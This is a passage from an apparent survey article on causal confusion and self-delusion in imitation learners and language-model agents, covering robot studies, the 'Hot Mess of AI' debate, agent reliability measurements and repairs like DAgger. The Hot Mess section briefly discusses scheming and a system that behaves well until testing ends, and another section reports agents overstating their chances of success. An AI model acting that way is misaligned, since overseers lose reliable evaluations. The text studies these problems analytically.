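As long as it remains there, any event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed that the learner could start again after a disaster, but this one does not. It also covers events that nobody has listed as dangerous, because it depends only on how rarely the demonstrator would cause them.

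However, the guarantee about unlikely events is very weak. The bound grows with the square of the number of steps and shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of how rare the event is. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the true model has at least a 99 percent chance of always staying among the leaders. With these values and two possible actions, the bound for even a single step is below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than about once in 10³⁴⁵⁶ times. The travel agency did far better than the bound suggests, but it is a small example designed to fit the method.

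The guarantees also depend on assumptions that may fail in practice. The true model has to be among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic for a real demonstrator. Engineers have to choose α well without knowing w. The guarantee about unlikely events also requires a "fair" setting, in which an action has the same consequences whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. In a real car, the driver would also have to answer in time to brake.

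Hidden knowledge breaks the fairness assumption. Consider the two boxes again, with someone placing the prize at random each round and the expert always knowing where it is. After enough rounds, every leading candidate predicts that the expert will open each box half the time. The lowest probabilities are then 1/2 and 1/2, so

P(ask) = 1 − (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.

The imitator built to ask never asks, so it still finds the frog half the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the setting isn't fair in the sense the theorem requires. The expert always gets the prize when it picks box 1, but the imitator doesn't always. The box works the same way for both. The results differ because the expert's choice depends on a fact missing from the imitator's history.

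One could try to restore fairness by making the prize's location in every round part of the expert's policy. The true policy would then be an endless random list of boxes, which the imitator's candidates would almost certainly not include, so the assumption that the true model is among them would fail instead. A hidden fact that never changes is less of a problem. If the prize is always in box 1, the imitator can learn from a few questions that the expert always opens that box, and can safely do the same.

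Asking for help when the candidates disagree can therefore correct an imitator that relies on the wrong visible cue, but it does not help when the candidates agree because they all lack the same information. Comparing two experts' answers, as Johnson and colleagues do, would reveal that this information is missing.

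## Whether the failures can be foreseen

Engineers can guard more easily against failures they foresee, so it matters whether confounding makes imitators less predictable. But "unpredictable" can mean three things. An agent may behave differently from one run to the next on the same task. It may fail in ways that held-out validation does not reveal. Or its failure may be impossible to work out in advance, even for someone who knows what causes what in the situation.

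If the brake-light car's controller has no randomness, the car will drive on every time a pedestrian steps out while the light is off. Held-out validation gives almost no warning of this failure, but someone who knows that braking turns on the light, and that the car relies on the light, can predict exactly what the car will do.

In the prize-or-frog problem, the agent's choice of box varies between runs, but it always forecasts a prize. Someone with the information that the experts had and the agent lacks can work out that this forecast will be wrong half the time.

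| Agent | Do repeated runs differ? | Does held-out validation reveal the failure? | Can someone who knows the causes foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake-light car | No | Barely | Yes, if they know that the car relies on the light |
| Prize-or-frog agent | The choice differs, the forecast does not | No | Yes, but not which runs will go wrong |

### Why held-out validation misses the problem

Held-out demonstrations come from the same demonstrators in the same circumstances as the training records, so a misleading cue goes along with the right action in both. The held-out error of two rules can differ by at most the share of held-out cases in which the rules give different answers. In the invented minute of footage, the brake-light rule and the driver disagreed in two of 600 frames. If a cup always stands beside a bowl in the demonstrations, reaching for the cup and reaching for a point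 beside the bowl never differ, so no amount of held-out data can distinguish them.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses this as a diagnostic. It trains several models that score about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models its method can find, the less the data determine which rule a model will learn.

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared imitators' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with their performance in 930 trials on a real, low-cost robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study tested four kinds of imitator, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations.

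Within each kind of imitator, versions with lower held-out error succeeded more often. But held-out error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did, and it did not predict success among versions trained on the same demonstrations. Across kinds of imitator, the ranking by held-out error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success, and the imitator with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials.

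That comparison is not entirely fair, because Cowling scored some imitators on predictions further into the future than others. Two of them, SmolVLA and π0.5, predicted over the same span. After 200 demonstrations their prediction errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38 percent of trials and π0.5 in 73 percent.

Nearly all of this difference came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm never moved. The imitator with the lowest error failed the same way in 96 percent of its trials. Its demonstrations began with a pause before the person moved the arm, and when Cowling cut the pause out of the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. The held-out scores did not indicate such an improvement. In every held-out demonstration the person eventually moves the arm, so none of them includes this failure.

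Cowling notes that this failure has the same form as the inertia problem in driving, where a stopped car stays stopped. An engineer who knew about that problem could have foreseen the failure from the pause alone. It was harder to foresee which copies would fail most often. Four versions of SmolVLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials, though their held-out errors differed by only about 1 percent.

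Among trials in which SmolVLA's arm did start, lower held-out error was strongly associated with success (rank correlation −0.81).

Validation scores can also mislead for reasons other than confounding. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, reports that the validation loss of a model trained on 100 demonstrations was lowest early in training, when the model never succeeded. By the end, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had reached 10 percent. The way the loss is calculated may be part of the reason. Cowling points out that for some popular robot models, the loss measures how well they repair a deliberately corrupted demonstration, not the quality of the action they finally choose.

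Tests on recorded drives show more directly how a model can score well by relying on the wrong cue. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reports that a simple planner without camera images had an average error about 20 percent lower than planners that used them.

### Changing one input, or letting the agent act

An engineer who suspects the brake light can try the intervention that de Haan and colleagues describe, switching the light on and off while leaving everything else in the picture alone. If the car's braking changes, the car is using the wrong cue. Fang and colleagues tested robots the same way, keeping the scene and changing only the instruction. Their result also made later failures easy to foresee, since anyone who knew which task a scene was paired with in training could usually guess what the robot would do, whatever the new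 instruction.

Engineers can test for self-delusion by changing the agent's own past action. They can write a randomly chosen box into the agent's history and compare the agent's forecast with what the box contains. With a language model, they could insert a random name as a paper's author and check whether the model's later text relies on it.

These tests work only if someone thinks of the right input. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of true causes among n separate inputs, and a camera image is not already divided into lights, pedestrians and road signs.

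Finding failures by letting the agent act takes less imagination. Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, shrank a robot model from 12 layers to 8 and tested the copy on 600 held-out recordings. The copy predicted the gripper 99.6 percent as accurately as the original and matched it on the direction of movement. Both then had to put an eggplant in a basket in simulation. The original succeeded in 15 of the first 24 attempts and in 40 of 72 overall. The copy often picked up the eggplant but never got it to the basket. Jia does not attribute this to confounding, but the case shows that a few trials can reveal a regular failure that does not show up in tests on recorded data.

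Rare failures take many more trials to find than common ones. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of trials, the chance of missing it in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty-four trials will almost certainly expose a failure that happens half the time, but they have about a 98 percent chance of missing one that happens once in a thousand trials. Catching the rarer failure with 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 trials. The trials also have to include whatever triggers the failure, and testing for the brake-light failure with real pedestrians would endanger them.

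### Working out a failure from a causal diagram

Some failures can be predicted from a causal diagram, without running the imitator. The diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects and marks which variables the imitator can see. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, prove a criterion for deciding from such a diagram whether an imitator can match a demonstrator's results.

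In one example, a driver listens for car horns, but the imitator has only cameras. Each of three places (ahead, behind and to the side) has a 50% chance of containing a car. The right action depends on whether the number of cars is odd, which the driver can hear from the horns. An imitator with cameras on every side can count the cars and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, odd and even are equally likely whatever the imitator sees, so every policy is right half the time. The diagram and the rule for the reward are enough to prove that more training cannot help.

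The test for a single decision is whether the imitator can see enough beforehand to account for every link between the action and the result, apart from the action's own effect. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) shows that plain behavior cloning is valid when the imitator sees everything that directly influenced the demonstrator's choice. For a series of decisions, Kumor and colleagues work backward from the last one, replacing the demonstrator's choice with the imitator's at each step. The order matters because a later decision can sometimes make up for an earlier one that the imitator could not copy.

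The prize-or-frog problem fails the test because the prize's location influences both the expert's choice and what the box contains, and nothing the agent can see accounts for that link. The brake-light problem passes because the pedestrian is in view. The diagram therefore shows that a good imitator is possible there, but not that training will produce one. To predict that, an engineer also has to find out which cue the network learned.

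A failed test means only that no policy learned from the records is sure to match the demonstrator in *every* world that fits the diagram. The imitator might still do well in a particular world.

### What past behavior leaves open

Someone without access to an agent's training or inner workings can predict its actions only from its past behavior. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves how much that behavior can reveal about what the agent will do in a new environment.

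The analysis assumes that the agent has an internal causal model and chooses whatever it expects to give the best result. The agent is also assumed to be "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to in the training environment. An observer sees the outcomes of every decision there, but not the agent's internal model. The agent then learns of a change in its environment, and the observer tries to identify decisions the agent will not take.

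Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40 percent of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. Now a second drug gives everyone good blood pressure. The records do not show how the other 60 percent would respond to either treatment in that condition, so the AI's model could contain different answers. Two of the models that fit the records perfectly make these predictions for the new situation:

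| Internal model | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Both models have the same causal diagram and differ only in how particular patients respond, so in this case knowing the diagram is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

The observer can do better if the new situation was common in training. In this example, the smallest advantage that the AI could believe treatment 1 to have is

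(success with 1 − success with 0, among patients who already had good blood pressure) − (share of other patients),

with each success rate counted as a share of all patients. The last term covers the worst case, in which treatment 0 would help all the other patients and treatment 1 none of them. Here that gives (0.4 − 0.2) − 0.6 = −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. If 90 percent of patients had started with good blood pressure, it would be (0.9 − 0.45) − 0.1 = 0.35. The AI would then choose treatment 1 whatever its internal model looked like.

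*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* also proves that watching the agent in several environments tightens such bounds. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, its past behavior rules out nothing. Allowing the agent's beliefs to be slightly wrong loosens the bounds. In the medical example, a modest allowance moves the bound from −0.4 to −0.55.

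These results offer little support for the idea that confusion makes agents hard to predict. The limits apply even to an agent with perfect beliefs about its training environment. A self-deluded agent falls outside the main theorems because it is not grounded, but someone who knows how engineers trained it can predict its mistaken forecast exactly, which is more than the observer can do with the competent medical AI.

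### Errors that change from run to run

The best-known study of whether AI errors repeat themselves is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. For each question, they split a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance.

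Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Their main measure is error-incoherence, the share of the total error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = (sum of variances over all questions) / (sum of errors over all questions).

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

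To apply the formula to the two confounded agents, we can score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and use squared error. The brake-light car fails to stop every time, so its bias² is 1, its variance is 0 and its error-incoherence is 0. If the prize stays in box 1, the other agent finds it half the time. Its bias² and variance are both 1/4, so its error-incoherence is 1/2. But its forecast is 1 every time when it should be 1/2, so the error-incoherence of the forecast is 0. Confounded agents can therefore have high or low error-incoherence, and the same agent can score high on its actions and low on its forecasts.

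Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related attitudes such as a wish to survive. They collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt.

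The share of the models' error that came from variance, or error-incoherence, rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose with model size, and that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced variance, as theory predicts, but this is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, which can't take an action 30 times and keep the average.

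One experiment did use pure imitators. Researchers trained small networks to copy the steps of a program searching for the lowest point of a function, then let the networks take steps of their own. Error-incoherence rose with every step, and bias fell faster than variance as network size increased. The networks ran without randomness, so the variance was between different starting points. The program's next step depended only on its current position, which the networks could see, so no hidden fact caused the errors.

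Nothing else in the study varies what a demonstrator knew or adds a misleading cue. The study does not measure confounding, so it cannot show that confounded agents are more erratic than others.

The "Hot Mess" paper's wider conclusion, that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, drew strong criticism. RobertM's forum essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a superhuman system that almost never erred could score close to 1 if its few errors were random. That score would not make the system any safer for people whose interests it opposed. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The essay also argues that most of the experiments found error-incoherence unchanged or lower in larger models, and that small networks that cannot reach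 a target are weak evidence about systems that could reach it but pursue something else.

Another forum critic questions the result about reasoning length. For some questions, short arguments may be able to support only one or two answers, while long arguments could support several. The questions themselves would then make long attempts vary more, whichever model was answering.

In reply to RobertM, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, apologized for a hastily written blog post about it and revised the post, but he defended the paper. He pointed out that two of its three main comparisons linked greater intelligence with more incoherent errors, and he regards the effect of task length as extremely robust. He argued that a system scheming against its users would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. If a model's errors are mostly variance, its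 bad behavior is at least less likely to be consistent across copies and over time.

The answer about scheming works only if the system misbehaves while researchers are measuring it, but RobertM worries about a system that behaves well until the test is over. In their revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with size "inconsistent", which fits the results better than either side's stronger claims. Another coauthor of the study conceded in the forum discussion that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency", the narrower idea that bears on whether repeated runs differ.

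### How reliable language-model agents are

Later measurements confirm that agents built on language models give different results on the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

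(2p − 1)².

An agent scores 0 if it succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, so the brake-light car would score 1.

Consistency was low throughout, even though the researchers turned off random sampling wherever the models allowed it. Over two years, accuracy rose rapidly but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Confidence matched actual success rates more closely in recent models, but on the general-assistant tasks it had not become noticeably better at distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones.

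An agent's results vary much more on some tasks than on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that results changed between runs on 18 to 46 percent of 50 repeated tasks, depending on the model. In a larger set of 87 tasks, the score on a typical task barely changed between runs, but scores on a minority of tasks varied widely. People can therefore learn which tasks an agent is erratic on by running it several times on each.

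Differences between runs can also be a warning sign. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analyzed 1,140 runs and found that agents were right 90 percent of the time under conditions where they chose their tools consistently and 61 percent of the time where they did not. Checking for consistency doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it misses an agent that makes the same confident mistake every time, as a confounded agent can.

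Agents' own forecasts are an unreliable way to foresee failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77 percent chance of success but succeeded on only 22 percent of tasks. Estimates made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. This pattern could come from self-delusion, in which an agent treats its own work as evidence that the work is right, or from ordinary overconfidence, and the result does not distinguish between them.

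None of these studies traces the variation between runs to confounding. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines chance, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan as possible sources. On long tasks, self-conditioning, in which a language model makes more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes, could add to the variation.

### Which kind of unpredictability confounding adds

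The strongest evidence that confounding makes agents less predictable comes from failures that held-out validation misses. In the Atari and driving experiments, some agents predicted demonstrations better but performed worse, and Cowling's motionless arm is a recent example on a real robot. The evidence does not show that confounding makes agents more erratic or that their failures are impossible to derive. The clearest failures follow directly from what the demonstrator knew and what the agent could see.

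How reassuring this is depends on who has that knowledge. The builders of the fruit-picking robot can notice that it has no sense of touch and expect trouble with hard fruit. Nobody can list all the information a language model is missing, because it is trained on the writing of millions of people, most of whom never recorded how they knew what they wrote. Its developers may understand self-delusion and still not know which of the model's sentences rest on a guess.

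## Whether later interaction removes the confusion

A confused imitator can improve by acting and learning from an expert's answers, a reward, or the results of its actions. Each kind of feedback has its own drawbacks, and they don't all correct the same mistake.

### Asking the expert again

The best-known fix is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a clone, let it act, and ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the clone reached. They add the answers to the training data, retrain the clone, and repeat. In the brake-light example, the clone drives toward a pedestrian while the light is off, and the driver labels that moment "brake". After enough such labels, the rule "brake if the light is on" no longer fits the data.

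Spencer and colleagues restate the guarantee. Plain cloning can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, but DAgger reduces the worst case to

u × T × ε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With an error rate of one percent over a hundred steps, the bound falls from 100 to u. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

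DAgger needs an expert who can quickly say what to do in situations the clone got into, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. They propose a family of methods called ALICE that uses only the old demonstrations and a good simulator. The simulator shows how often the clone reaches each situation, and training then corrects for the difference from the demonstrator. Suppose the driver's footage contains one frame in 600 with a pedestrian ahead and the light still off, while the clone meets 30 such frames in 600. Training could give the driver's one frame 30 times its usual weight, so that an error on it counts 30 times as much. This works only if the demonstrator visited every situation the clone will reach. If some are missing, there are no frames to reweight for them, and an expert still has to be asked what to do there.

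### Searching for the misleading input

de Haan and colleagues try to find out which inputs the expert was using. Because the possible sets of causes are so numerous, they train one network to imitate the expert with randomly chosen inputs blanked out, and tell it which ones are missing. The result is in effect a different driver for every set. One of them sees only the light, another only the pedestrian.

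They then choose among these drivers in one of two ways. In the expert version, they collect the situations where the drivers disagree most and ask the expert only about those. In the reward version, each trial picks a set of inputs, runs the matching driver and records its total reward. A simple regression estimates how much each input helps or hurts, and later trials favor the inputs that seem to help. The reward version needs no expert and only the total reward from each run, but it requires running the bad drivers too.

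On MountainCar and Hopper, the reward version identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trials. The expert version needed far fewer questions than DAgger, which took hundreds of answers to do as well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But asking the expert did not help on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for scoring well.

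The search also needs inputs that are already separate. For Atari, a second network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, which lowered performance somewhat even without a misleading cue. In Pong, the method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the symbol showing the last action. When the researchers deliberately mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward after 20 expert questions fell from −140 to −165.

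None of this helps when the cause is missing altogether. No subset of the agent's inputs says which box holds the prize.

### Confounding or distribution shift

Spencer and colleagues object to calling the brake-light problem causal. They use the standard definition, by which a situation s and an action a are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). If s is the whole picture, including the pedestrian, the two are equal because s contains everything that influenced the driver. Spencer and colleagues attribute the failure to too little data, or to a model too limited to represent the driver's rule.

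The earlier invented minute of footage shows how both camps can be right. The light is on in 30 frames, and the driver is braking in 29 of them, so P(brake | light on) is 97 percent. Switching the light on by hand would leave the driver braking in the usual 30 frames out of 600, so P(brake | do(light on)) is 5 percent. Braking is badly confounded with the light alone, but not with the complete picture. A network that learned to use the complete picture would avoid the problem, but training does little to encourage this.

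Spencer and colleagues concede that a cause the agent truly cannot observe would hurt its performance even with unlimited data. Distribution shift still matters in that case. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* tested imitation of an expert who had information missing from the records. The imitator reached the best possible score when the hidden context had the same distribution as it did for the expert, and did worse the more the two distributions differed.

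In the windy maze from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, practice did not remove the confusion because nothing in the practice conditions penalized trusting the compass. The paper tested four ordinary methods, three of which practiced in the maze as well as copying records. While the wind behaved as it had for the expert, they scored about as well as versions that left out the compass, and sometimes appeared better. When the wind changed, all four fell to zero success in the medium maze, while the versions without the compass succeeded 74 to 91 percent of the time, against 88 percent for the expert. Someone had to supply those successful versions with a causal diagram showing that the compass should be ignored.

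The remedy therefore depends more on what is missing than on the name. Reweighting can be enough if the demonstrations contain the right cue, but otherwise someone has to supply outside knowledge.

The November 2026 robotics paper *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* does not settle on one name for the problem. It surveys the fixes for stalled cars, copied actions and ignored instructions, and notes that none has been shown to transfer to another case.

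Its own fix is just as specific. A person takes over when a robot is about to fail, and a small add-on network learns to correct the robot's main model. The add-on is not shown the main model's planned action, although showing it would be the obvious design. An add-on that receives the planned action learns to cancel it and substitute a complete action of its own, which it is far too small to get right. In simulation, the main model alone placed a soft pad correctly 57.5 percent of the time. Adding the network raised this to 95 percent, but the version that received the planned action reached only 40 percent.

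When a real robot had to push plugs into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised its success rate from 10 to 53 percent. A form of DAgger given the same two hours reached 20 percent, and a method that learned from a reward reached 3 percent. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts, but the results suggest that knowing which input is misleading can help more than a general remedy when interaction time is limited.

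### Teaching an agent that its choice is not evidence

Ortega and colleagues designed a repair for self-delusion that they call counterfactual teaching. Training goes as follows:

1. The trainers pick a hidden fact at random and tell the expert but not the agent.
2. The agent predicts what the expert will do, then draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert reveals what it would have done, and the agent pays a penalty of −log P(expert's action). It pays nothing for the action it took itself.
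4. The world responds to the agent's action, and the agent also learns to predict that response.

Suppose the prize stays in one box for two rounds. The expert's records never contain a frog, so they can't show what to do after finding one. In training, the agent sometimes opens box 1 and finds the frog, and the expert then always says "box 2", so the agent learns to switch. It also learns that opening a box at random finds the prize half the time.

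In the earlier example with five slot machines, the same training would teach the agent to stop treating its own choices as evidence. After losing on a machine, a deluded agent gives that machine a 27 percent chance of being the expert's next choice. Counterfactual teaching leads to the correct figure, 14 percent.

In this procedure, as in DAgger, an expert comments on situations that the agent brought about, but Ortega and colleagues point out that the reasons differ. DAgger helps less as the clone's predictions approach perfection. When a fact is hidden from the agent, however, the bias remains "no matter how expressive the agent model is", so the expert's answers are still needed.

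Old records cannot replace the expert. If the agent opens box 1 where the recorded expert opened box 2, the record doesn't show what box 1 contained. Another record that began with box 1 would not show this either, because the prize may have been somewhere else that day. Ortega and colleagues call learning from records alone an open problem and say it needs assumptions about what was hidden. Providing an expert for a language model would be extremely hard, because trainers would need people who knew what each original writer knew and could say what that writer would have written next after the model's own words.

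### Learning from the results of its own actions

Retraining on own actions needs no expert. Douglas and colleagues prove that it removes self-delusion in a simple setting with one hidden fact o, one action a and one result s. Write τ(s | a, o) for the probability of the result given both, and π(a | o) for the expert's policy. From the expert's records, the model learns

P(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s | a, o) × P(o) × π(a | o) / P(a).

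When the agent acts without knowing o, its choice and the hidden fact are independent, so from its own records it learns

P(s | a) = Σₒ τ(s | a, o) × P(o).

For the two boxes, the first formula gives a prize probability of 1 and the second gives 1/2. The agent only has to act, with the hidden fact freshly randomized, and observe the result, without anyone revealing the fact.

Later interaction can remove the confusion only if the model sees what follows from its output. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text goes back into its training data with nothing to correct it, training on that text will only confirm the model's delusions. For example, if a model wrote "Maxwell" as the author, the data must also show somebody finding out that the author was not Maxwell.

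The failures also have to stay in the training data. Many training pipelines keep only an agent's successful attempts. If engineers did that with the boxes, every remaining record would show a prize, whichever box the agent opened. The retrained model would again compute P(prize | a) = 1.

### The convergence theorem and the card game

Keeping only the successes is, however, just what cures predictor-policy incoherence. Douglas and colleagues define one round of retraining as replacing the policy π with

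G(π)(a | s) = P(a | s, win),

where the probability is taken over the agent's own runs. Their theorem states that repeating this step brings the policy as close as one likes to an optimal one, and that the incoherence measure κ shrinks to zero.

In the three-card game, where three diamonds always win and an opening heart wins half the time, the imitator starts by opening with a diamond a third of the time. Every game that it opens with a diamond is a win, while only half of its heart games are. Keeping the wins therefore doubles the odds of a diamond each round:

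| Rounds of retraining | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Longer plans take only slightly longer to recover. In the ten-card version, the imitator opens with a diamond in one game out of 257. Each round doubles the odds of that opening, so the imitator plays it in half of games after eight rounds and in more than 99 percent after fifteen.

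The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a reward that is either a win or a loss at the end. The agent must see the full state, with no hidden facts. Each round uses exact probabilities, as if the agent had played infinitely many games. Most importantly, the starting policy must give every action some chance in every situation.

That last condition can easily fail. An imitator that always takes its most probable action opens every game with a heart. Its own records contain no diamonds, so it will keep winning half its games however often it is retrained on them. A small batch of games can also lack diamond openings by chance. A thousand ten-card games would contain about four on average, and about one batch in fifty would contain none.

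Douglas and colleagues tried the method on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games and conditioned it on winning. It then played a random opponent, and they retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scores 1 and a draw 1/2:

| Rounds of retraining | Score going first | Score going second | Incoherence going first | Incoherence going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
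| 0 | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Incoherence fell and then rose again, and when the model went first, incoherence ended higher than it started. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees less incoherence only in the limit. But the experiment shows only that retraining improves play, not that it does so by making the model more coherent.

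### What held the padlock player back

The padlock experiment is the most direct test of what curing self-delusion does to ability. The recorded experts knew the whole 15-switch code, but the model could not see the last five positions, which changed every game. The researchers trained a small network on expert games, then retrained it on its own games, marking each as a success or a failure:

| Training | Delusion measure | Games won |
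|---|---|---|
| Expert games only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random games only | not given | 0.05% |

The delusion measure starts at the natural logarithm of 4, the score a model would get if it were certain of something that happens one time in four. The win rates are consistent with 1,667 and 1,746 wins in 10,240 games. If that many games were played, chance alone could explain the difference.

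If false belief had been holding the player back, correcting it should have helped more. Missing information can't fully explain the player's difficulty either. Five unknown switches have only 32 settings, so a player who knows nothing about them can try every setting in 31 flips. Even with the experts' maximum of 15 moves, a player could use about five on the known switches and spend the rest searching, which would find the code about a third of the time.

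A player that flips each unknown switch no more than once tries at most six settings, counting the one it starts from, and so wins at most 6/32, or 18.75 percent, of its games. Both of the model's win rates are just below that. The most likely explanation is that the model never learned to search, which the missing information made necessary. Experts never flip a switch back, so the model had no example of this to copy. If it rarely flipped one back in its own games, retraining gave it almost no examples either.

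In an appendix, Douglas and colleagues describe a smaller lock with three unknown switches. After flipping all three, the deluded model is almost certain that the lock will open, although it has tried only four of the eight settings. They say that a retrained model is generally more likely to open the lock, because it has seen attempts fail and can choose to try more combinations. Their claim is plausible, but the gain on the large lock was too small to show that it is true.

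### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Language models have a related weakness that further training may reduce. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but the best model in the basic test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error.

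To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers to control how many were wrong. They scored each turn by whether the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as they injected more errors, an effect called self-conditioning.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

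Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success rather than the most likely continuation of the text. Or the models may have avoided the problem because their earlier reasoning is deleted between turns, so they consider each turn anew. The second explanation has some support. The models' reasoning did not refer back to old answers, and removing old turns from the context also helped models that do not reason at length.

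Self-conditioning resembles self-delusion but may not be an example of it. Someone who has written a column of wrong sums is probably careless and likely to get the next one wrong, and a model that read its own errors this way would go on to write as a careless person does. Sinha and colleagues do suggest that the model drifts toward a personality that makes errors. But they do not test for a hidden cause, and their task has no fact that a demonstrator knew and the model did not, so the model could just be copying a pattern. Its past errors may also be fair evidence that it will err again, whereas a randomly chosen box is no evidence of where the prize is.

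Later work suggests that interaction may not fully remove the confusion. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before solving it themselves. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The strongest models lost little. On one set of competition problems, Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 98.75 to 95 percent after seeing two wrong solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 to 18 percent after seeing one.

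Telling the models outright that the solution was wrong did not solve the problem. Training them to start afresh after rejecting a draft helped but did not solve it either. On an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts were still closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made without one. Many of the drafts came from other models, so a model can be influenced by a mistake it did not make. That fits copying better than self-delusion. It also favors the second explanation offered by Sinha and colleagues, because the models in this test could not avoid looking back at the draft.

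In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) studied a simpler error in Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning turned off. The model kept a count that rose by one at each step, and Serval once replaced its answer with a number ten too high. The error persisted in all 20 runs. When an exact reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

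In a harder test, irrelevant text before each message kept disrupting the count, and the model received a single reminder after its first mistake. Of 15 runs, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those later went wrong again. The task required the model to carry its last number forward, so this is not clear evidence of confounding either. But it does show that a model may need correct information repeatedly while the old error remains in its context.

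### What repair does to the risk

The repairs differ in what they demand:

| Repair | Expert during training | Reward | Trials by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reweighting old demonstrations | No | No | In a simulator |
| Targeted search, expert version | For a few situations | No | Yes |
| Targeted search, reward version | No | One total per run | Yes |
| Counterfactual teaching | Yes, and told the hidden fact | No | Yes |
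| Retraining on own actions | No | A record of success, to cure incoherence | Yes |

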